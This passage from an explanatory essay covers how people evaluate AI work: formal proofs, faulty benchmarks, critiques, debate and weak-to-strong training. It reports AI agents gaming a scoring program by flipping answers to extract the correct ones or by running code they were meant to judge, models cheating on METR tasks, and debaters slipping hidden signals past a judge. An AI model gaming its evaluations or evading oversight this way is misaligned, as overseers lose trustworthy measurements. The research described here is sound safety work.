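External feedback can also guide revision. The original proof was bloated. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a community project that found the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the library. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Automatically deleting everything the main theorems didn't use removed only about 8% of the code, and the reduced version never compiled.

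Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, got much further with colleagues and Claude. He replaced definitions with their full contents until he had one long, flat proof. He then looked for simplifications that the division into files had hidden, and restructured the result. Some parts needed new arguments. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Claude wrote all the code, and ITHome notes that no mathematician had read the whole proof.

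Letting an AI system rewrite 99.5% of an argument that nobody understands would normally be reckless, but it was safe here because the kernel could recheck the result and the five theorems still had to match the original statements word for word. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through Lean's comparison tool, which applied six kernels (those in the table, plus a stricter setting of Lean's own), and it passed after five hours. The method can protect only what the checker measures, so the kernels would still have accepted the proof if the rewriting had made its central idea harder to see.

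### What the checkers did not judge

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true and what else its proof makes possible. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO.

The proof's overall plan is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how far a certain sum over primes can rise above its expected value, over arbitrarily distant stretches of numbers. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2, the sum would eventually exceed that limit. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left as well.

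Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate, which is also the part people are struggling to explain. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft in the language of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about primes, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person has fully reviewed either. An explanation of a correct proof can be wrong, and a proof checker wouldn't catch the error.

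The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The objection about certainty is weak because it applies to almost any long proof, and few published theorems have been checked as thoroughly as this one. The statement is right, for now, that nobody can claim to understand the proof. On responsibility, Terence Tao has noted that there is at least a human author to consult, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But Alpöge himself said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it (Mint, 2026).

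How much this matters depends on what mathematicians want from the proof. Many existing results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them without knowing why the hypothesis holds. Others hoped for new methods. Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it offers either.

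The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, uses a slower process of evaluation. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

Alpöge had said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated this false claim as fact. On 23 November, he said that he had been joking, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. The checkers had examined every step of the mathematics but not the page count, so readers had only his word for it.

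### Manuscripts with and without formal proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Next Web put the number at 722 in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Later reports give slightly lower figures, with 719 manuscripts in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* and 706 significant results in Understanding AI. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

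Manuscripts without formal proofs need ordinary refereeing, and the author's fluent writing is little evidence that the argument is correct. Manuscripts with formal proofs are easier to check, but someone must confirm that each Lean statement matches the one in the manuscript. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's contributors had done this in advance. New results rarely have a Lean statement that was checked beforehand, and the system that wrote the proof may also have written the statement.

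Suppose that 300 of the 722 manuscripts lack formal proofs and that refereeing each of these takes 40 hours. Refereeing all 300 would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. If confirming a formal statement takes 4 hours, the other 422 would need 1,688 hours, less than one year. These figures are invented, but they show that formalisation can greatly reduce the human work without eliminating it.

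Larger libraries should reduce it further, because more new results will use definitions that people have already examined. Mehta reports that Axiom Math has formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. The company's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean. The kernel can confirm the proofs, but a slightly wrong definition may still lead to valid proofs about the wrong objects. Someone has to compare the definitions with the originals, and until then any result that relies on them is uncertain too.

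### Proving that software is correct

Proof checkers also work on software, where a single proof can cover every possible input. De Moura says that before AI, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so companies did it only in critical areas such as cryptography.

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a cheaper way to verify cryptographic code written in Rust. Software tools translate the code into Lean, AI systems find proofs that it meets its mathematical specification, and Lean's kernel checks every proof. They point out that the AI systems can't make the result unsound. However, if a tool mistranslates the Rust code, a valid proof may not apply to the program that people actually run.

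Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) avoided part of this problem by working with machine code, the instructions that the processor carries out. In *AlphaProof Code*, they proved security properties of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One property is that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines specify what the processor's instructions do and which properties the software should have.

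A human evaluator therefore has to check only 0.4% of the text, and can leave the rest to the kernel. But that is still 26,000 lines, compared with one line for the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and an error in them could make the proof worthless. The specification also determines what counts as secure, so the proof doesn't cover any danger the specification leaves out, such as someone reading messages over the user's shoulder.

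### When the tests are wrong

Most software has tests but no proof of correctness. Earlier sections showed that wrong programs can pass weak tests. Tests can also reject correct programs, which makes an AI system look worse than it is and, in training, penalizes it for correct programs.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported. The benchmark gives AI systems real faults from open-source software to patch, and tests check whether each patch works. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a system that fixed every fault correctly could in the worst case score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading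 models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could come partly from memory.

The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Checking those problems still made sense because, as models improve, they solve most problems with sound tests, and faulty tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures. Eventually, differences in scores reflect errors in the tests more than differences between models.

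Test results are also hard to interpret when a model cheats. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the estimate, even though the model might have been able to do the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR did not consider its figures robust.

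More test runs wouldn't narrow this range, because a test only checks whether the output meets a condition. Someone still has to decide whether the method was legitimate. That decision is easy when the instructions clearly forbid reading the answer file. It is harder when a model finds a shortcut that nobody thought to forbid and that a good engineer might also have taken.

Passing tests is only part of what a software project's maintainers look for when they decide whether to accept a patch. They also consider whether it fits the design, whether it duplicates existing code, and whether the next programmer will understand it. They could write tests for some of this, but much of it is a matter of judgement.

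### Whether review is what holds software back

If AI writes code much faster than people can evaluate it, coding activity should rise more than the output of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

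Slow review is one possible explanation for this gap. Programmers may also be using code that is easy to produce for experiments they never meant to release, or putting more changes into each release. Combining many changes into a working product takes time even if every change is correct. Slow review is also a poor explanation for the downloads, because it doesn't stop people from downloading a program that is already out. Users may not want more software.

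Two observations would help separate these explanations. If review is the constraint, finished work should pile up in front of reviewers, as it did at the company with the "2x" mandate, and adding reviewers should increase releases. If the constraint is too little demand, or too few ideas for software worth having, more reviewers would clear the queue without much changing the number of users. The aggregate figures are consistent with evaluation being the bottleneck, but they don't establish it.

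### Feedback that is late, expensive or unsafe

External feedback is less useful when each result takes years. Suppose an AI system proposes treatments to prevent a disease that develops over ten years. Researchers can test a hundred treatments at the same time, but they can't use the results to design better ones until the ten years are over. In mathematics, a system can attempt a proof, run it through a proof checker and use the result to try again within minutes. Generating proposals faster gives the medical researchers more treatments to choose from, but it doesn't shorten the wait for results.

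They could use an earlier sign, such as a substance in the blood that tends to rise before the disease appears. This speeds up the feedback but brings back the problem of overoptimisation, because a treatment may lower the substance without preventing the disease. Only the slow trial can show whether the early sign is still reliable for the new treatments.

When failures are rare, testing can require too many trials to be practical. If a device fails in a share *q* of its uses, the chance that it survives *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This chance drops below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*q*. Showing with 95% confidence that the device fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes a day, testing a single device would take 82 years. Testing a thousand devices at once would take a month, but few organisations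 could build a thousand copies of something as large as a power station.

Some tests are too dangerous to run. Engineers can't safely disable every cooling system of a nuclear reactor near a city to see whether its design can cope, or give an AI system great power to see whether it would abuse that power. They usually turn to scale models and simulations instead. These provide an external check only to the extent that their assumptions come from somewhere other than the system being evaluated. If an AI system that misunderstands how the fuel behaves designs the reactor and also writes the simulation, the same misunderstanding can enter both, and the simulation then won't reveal the error.

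## Helping a weaker evaluator with critiques, debate and weak labels

When a test would take too long or be too dangerous, someone has to judge the work by examining it. An evaluator who is less capable than the generator can get help from another AI system, provided the help is easier to check than the work. Most methods of scalable oversight are based on this idea. The helper may point out flaws, take over part of the checking or argue against the generator.

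### Critiques

A critique points to a flaw, so the evaluator only has to confirm it. Suppose a 40-page lease gives the tenant 30 days' notice on page 4 and 60 days' notice on page 31. A reader might need an hour to find the contradiction, but could confirm it in a minute if a model quoted both clauses.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. For example, one summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting was a video game. The researchers asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques. Those with help listed about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer.

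People who listed more criticisms with help might just have accepted bad ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had writers plant hard-to-spot flaws in summaries. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

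The task was not hard for people, who needed ten minutes at most, and most of the extra flaws were minor. Jan Leike, who worked on the study, suggests in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the people may not have been very careful, or that even a fairly weak model is good at noticing random flaws. If so, the experiment shows that critiques can correct inattention, but it is weaker evidence that they help people judge work beyond their ability.

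### CriticGPT and false alarms

Two years later, OpenAI tested critiques on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. To train it, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Each programmer described the bug and then rated several critiques of the altered code. Someone who had planted a bug could easily tell which critiques caught it. The programmers also tried their bugs on an existing critic model and were asked to keep only those it missed at least once in three attempts.

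For comparison, programmers from the group that helped train ChatGPT reviewed the same code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the programmers wrote shorter reviews. The programmers also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to find.

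Raters preferred the models' critiques of inserted bugs to the programmers' critiques more than 80% of the time. The result for ChatGPT's own bugs is less clear. The paper's abstract says that raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT.

The models also raised many more false alarms than people did, either inventing bugs or flagging trivial ones. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, because they deleted some of its comments. They still raised more than programmers working alone, so they evidently accepted some of the invented bugs.

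A critic model can usually catch more bugs by making more claims, but more of those claims will be wrong. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

Suppose one critique criticises two passages and scores 3.0, while another criticises five and scores 2.4. A bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the short critique ahead by 3.2 to 2.9, but a bonus of 0.3 puts the long one ahead by 3.9 to 3.6. The researchers did not know which bonus would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each one.

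They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critiques clearly directed attention to suspicious answers, but comparing the two figures isn't a fair measure of how much critiques improve a reviewer's judgement. The 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem, and a persuasive critique could also have led reviewers to mark down a good answer.

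### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic model that reports no flaws may have found none, or it may have detected something that it didn't put into words. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, they took the answer that the model considered less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers took the answer with the less serious ones. The discriminator–critique gap is

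average quality when the model's detection decides − average quality when its critiques decide.

If the first method selected answers rated 5.6 out of 7 on average and the second selected answers rated 5.3, the gap would be 0.3. A positive gap suggests that the model can identify some poor answers without explaining why they are poor.

The gap was positive for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. It was negative for addition and for a reading test, where critiques worked better than the model's own detection. Critiques can do better because a person checks them and can throw out the wrong ones. As models became more capable, the gap on summaries stayed about the same. Leike found this gap surprisingly small but worried that it didn't shrink.

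A positive gap doesn't always mean that the model has found a flaw and failed to report it. Saunders and colleagues note that the model might instead predict a low rating because it recognises the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor.

### Recursive reward modelling

Critiques help people evaluate a single piece of work. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains AI assistants to help with evaluation, then uses them to help train further assistants, so that people can evaluate harder and harder tasks.

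Suppose that a city asks an AI system whether to build a flood barrier, and the system writes a 300-page report. The city's engineers can't check all of it, so they divide the evaluation into parts:

1. They train a first helper to find the passage behind each citation. People can judge its work by comparing that passage with the report's claim.
2. They train a second helper to turn each calculation into a short program. People run the program, and use the first helper to confirm that its inputs match the sources.
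3. They train a third helper to look for conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. It might object that the report assumes rainfall will keep rising as it did in one unusual decade. People use the first two helpers to judge whether such objections are right.
4. The engineers evaluate the whole report with all three helpers, and their verdicts become the reward for training a better report writer.

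The better writer could then help people evaluate something harder, such as a plan for the whole river. Leike argues that if evaluation is easier than generation, a person with AI help has an advantage over an AI generator of similar ability. He expects the method to work long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

Mistakes can spread from one stage to the next. If the first helper has learned to produce passages that look relevant but aren't, the people judging the second and third helpers will rely on bad evidence. A report can also mislead even if all its parts are sound, for example by leaving out a cheaper alternative to the barrier.

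Some questions may not break down into easier ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. The answer may depend on complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about climate change. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they don't know whether it can support further steps.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

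In a debate, an AI system has to defend its answer against an opponent that gains from exposing its mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Suppose a judge wants to know the total of 1,024 invoices but has time to read only one. The first debater says the total is £600,000, and the second says it is lower. The first must give a total for each half of the pile, say £310,000 and £290,000. The judge checks that these add up to £600,000, and the second debater chooses which half to dispute. The first debater then divides that half in the same way. After ten rounds, they are arguing about a single invoice, which the first debater says is for £900. The judge opens it and finds that it is for £600, so the second debater wins.

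If the claimed total is too high, the figure claimed for at least one of the two halves must also be too high. An honest opponent who knows the invoices can therefore trace the error to a single page. If the total is right, the first debater can give the true figure every time, and the last invoice will match it.

Debate also helps with questions about strategy. In the game discussed earlier, a complete strategy had to cover 10²⁰ sequences. In a debate about whether an opening is good, one side plays the opening and the other plays against it. The judge sees only one of those sequences, but if the opening is good, the first side has a winning reply to whatever the other side plays.

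Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides of a debate play optimally. If the judge instead had a certificate from a single AI system, it could settle only questions in NP.

In a small experiment on debate, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, which could see the whole image and argued for different digits, took turns choosing the pixels.

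The theorem assumes that debaters can find the best possible move, however much computing power that takes. Later protocols require much less from them, but debate still depends on one of the two being truthful. If both debaters have the same misconception, or if they cooperate, they may never dispute the claim that matters.

### Obfuscated arguments

The invoice debate works because an honest opponent can tell which half is wrong, but sometimes it can't. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. The debater argues that no number up to the square root divides it, and splits this range in half again and again. The honest opponent can run a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To win, the opponent would have to guess correctly, about 3,300 times in a row, which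 half contains the smaller factor.

Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). The dishonest debater only needs an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw, and it doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. In this example, the judge could run the quick test too, but many questions have no such shortcut. The judge also can't reject every argument that is too long to search, because some correct arguments are just as long.

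*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

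Suppose the prover divides the range of possible factors into 1,000 parts. The estimator can give each part a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A dishonest prover doesn't know which part contains the factor, so it has no good way to show that any of these estimates is wrong.

Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The main assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. The argument about factors isn't stable. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent claims all being true, lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to about 37%. Requiring stability keeps a dishonest prover from relying on such an argument, but a correct argument that depends on every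 one of 1,000 steps is unstable too. The guarantee is therefore more likely to apply to questions on which the honest side has more evidence than it needs.

### Questioning one system from a saved state

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, try to remove the need for a truthful debater. They use the fact that an evaluator who runs an AI system on its own computers can save the system's state and return to it later. This is like questioning a witness, erasing the witness's memory of the question and then asking another one, so the witness can't adapt the second answer to the first question.

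The method is meant for computations that depend on many outside judgements. For example, an AI system might decide whether a company has broken the law by combining 1,000 judgements about individual passages from hundreds of pages of records. Having experts repeat all 1,000 would be too expensive. The method applies if the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a certain share of the judgements changed.

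The system first commits to a complete record of its work, including all 1,000 judgements. The evaluator then asks for small pieces of the record, returning the system to the saved state before each request. Some pieces show whether the system combined the judgements correctly, while others contain individual judgements that an expert checks.

Suppose the correct verdict would stay the same if up to 10% of the judgements were changed. If the system combined its judgements correctly but reached the wrong verdict, more than 10% of them must be false. The chance that a random sample of *t* judgements contains no false ones is then less than 0.9^*t*, which is below 5% when *t* is 29. An expert can therefore check 29 randomly chosen judgements instead of all 1,000.

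Guan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with a digit classifier in place of the expert. The largest computation combined about 67 million of the classifier's judgements, and the evaluator had to check only 80 of them. The researchers acknowledge that this test was very simple. The computation was a majority vote, and the evaluator could have estimated its result without the AI system's help by sampling about as many judgements. The method would be needed for computations that combine judgements in more complicated ways, and nobody has shown how many real tasks of that kind are robust.

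The guarantee fails for many important tasks because changing one judgement can change the verdict. This happens when the case against a company depends on a single email, or when a program has a single security hole. The guarantee also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the evaluator doesn't reset.

### What else an honest debate can convey

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict may influence the judge in other ways. Suppose two systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The winning debater could choose evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, though the judge wasn't asked about that. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses this example and studies a mathematical version of the problem.

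In one version of debate, the first debater reports a probability at each step, and the opponent can object if the report is too far from the truth. Since both sides estimate these probabilities from samples, the rules have to tolerate small errors. The debater can therefore raise every report slightly to signal "yes" to a side question, or lower every report to signal "no". Each signal is weak, but they add up over many rounds. For small shifts, the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, so a debater that halves its shifts can compensate with four times as many rounds.

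Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also object to the average error over many recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average but a constant shift doesn't, so averaging over 100 rounds exposes a shift about one tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. This check gives the judge more work and covers only the strategy they studied. A debater could still keep its average error near zero by alternating high and low reports in a prearranged pattern.

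The paper proves that a debater can pass on information about a side question without losing the debate. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the information or believe anything false because of it. This possibility may not matter to someone who only needs the verdict, but it matters more if people also use the record of the debate to decide who should pay for the bridge.

### Experiments with debate

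Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story, and each defended a different answer to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program showed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Language model judges did so 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help.

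These are large improvements, but the judges without help had only the question and two possible answers, so they could do little more than guess. The experiment mainly tested whether debate can supply missing information, so it provides less evidence about whether debate helps a judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

The more persuasive the debaters were, the more often the judges got the right answer. In a debate, the other side can quote the passage that contradicts a false claim. The AI systems studied by Hackenburg and colleagues had no opponent to do this, and they persuaded people with large numbers of claims whether or not the claims were true.

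In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also used mathematics, programming and logic problems, with weaker language models as judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one system, which may be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every kind of task. It also gave better results than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, the results were mixed, which is less encouraging for cases where an AI system is simply more capable than its judge.

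Later experiments have supported debate's advantage over a single adviser. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates, and found that judges became more accurate as the models became better debaters. Training a single adviser to be persuasive had no such benefit. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after a discussion with one. In both studies, however, a reliable answer already existed. None of these experiments tests a debate in which both systems understand the subject far better than any available judge. The judge success rate that Engels and colleagues projected for a 400-point gap was barely above chance.

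### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Critiques and debates aim to improve an evaluator's judgements. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a capable model could learn to do a task well from labels based on judgements that remain poor. The model may already have learned a lot about the task in earlier training, in which case the labels only have to indicate what people want.

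Nobody could yet test this with people supervising a much more capable system, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on the correct labels. They measured success by

performance gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

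Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 78% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 18 of the 30 points, or 60% of the gap. It would recover none of the gap if it only copied the weak model's answers.

The strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. To achieve this, they had to change the training to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when these conflicted with the labels. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how developers use human judgements.

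The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's. For example, people who believe that the capital is always the largest city will label Sydney as the capital of Australia and Istanbul as the capital of Turkey. A strong model can identify the largest cities, so it can easily learn this rule and repeat every mistake. A small model that confuses cities more or less at random makes mistakes that follow no simple rule, so the strong model is less likely to imitate them. Wilson and colleagues found a similar difference between random and systematic errors in their experiments on voting.

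Calculating the recovered gap requires correct labels, both to train the comparison model and to measure accuracy. On a task that people can't evaluate, a developer could train a model this way but wouldn't know how much of the gap it had recovered.

### What companies use

Critiques are the only one of these methods with well-documented use at scale, mainly for reviewing code. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to build similar models into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT itself was not suitable for practical use, and describes a newer reviewer that can read a whole software project and run its code. By October 2025, this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and it reviewed every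 pull request within the company. Google has added a similar feature to its programming agent Jules, which examines every change the agent proposes before the user sees it (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*).

Programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so Trębacz and colleagues accept that theirs will miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They judge whether a comment is worth making by

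P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would waste an hour later, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 8 minutes, the chance has to be above 83%. In training, by contrast, OpenAI uses automated checks that catch as many errors as possible, because a false alarm there doesn't interrupt anybody.

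The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But these figures count only the problems it reports, and the reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so they may well share blind spots. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in people's code, and the difference grew when it had less computing power. The bugs in Codex's code may simply have been harder to find, but shared blind spots could also explain the result.

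Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Automated code review is an exception only if scalable oversight is defined broadly. It helps programmers decide what to accept, whereas more elaborate methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling are meant to produce verdicts reliable enough to train systems that people could not otherwise evaluate.

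## Automated research, and alignment research as the hardest case

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. A recent test on open-ended questions suggests that evaluation is not yet the main limit on such research. If it were, we would expect AI systems to produce good work that people struggle to recognise, but experts could easily tell that the work in this test was poor.

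### Questions that researchers had already answered

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central question of a research paper that was finished but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper then marked the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues ran this test, which they call a shadow evaluation, on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table have changed too much for a model to handle them reliably.

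The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so the engineering went better than predicted, but the research did not. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

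The agents' first ideas resembled the ones the authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data. When they failed, it concluded that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who marked its paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

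The agents could also get feedback from AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. The researchers point out that they can't tell how good the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejects everything would never accept a bad paper, but it couldn't help anyone find a good one, so measuring accuracy would require testing the reviewer on good papers too.

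A second attempt at the table question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, but the evidence still comes from only two questions. The markers knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They released the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

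*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports the related result that automated researchers, given comparable background, often failed to reach the key decisions that human researchers had made. This is weaker evidence of poor research, because a different decision may be just as good.

In the shadow evaluations, the quality of the research limited progress, and people could judge that quality well because they had already spent months on the same questions. Nobody has that advantage when an AI system is the first to answer a question.

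### Research that a program can score

AI agents have done much better when a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The score was the fraction recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels, so 1 means the whole gap was closed. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

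The score was for one pair of small models and one kind of data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method made programming results worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

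The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the programming task, the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak model's labels whether a piece of code was correct, but some agents ran the code to find out. Agents also worked out how to extract correct answers from the scoring program. An agent could submit its answers to all the test questions, change one answer from "yes" to "no", and submit them again. If the score rose, the correct answer was "no". The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but had not predicted the tricks.

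Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems lack one. It suggests that evaluation could become the core bottleneck in alignment research, because agents can easily try many ideas but people still have to check that the experiments can be trusted. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. This supports Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for ideas that people can still follow.

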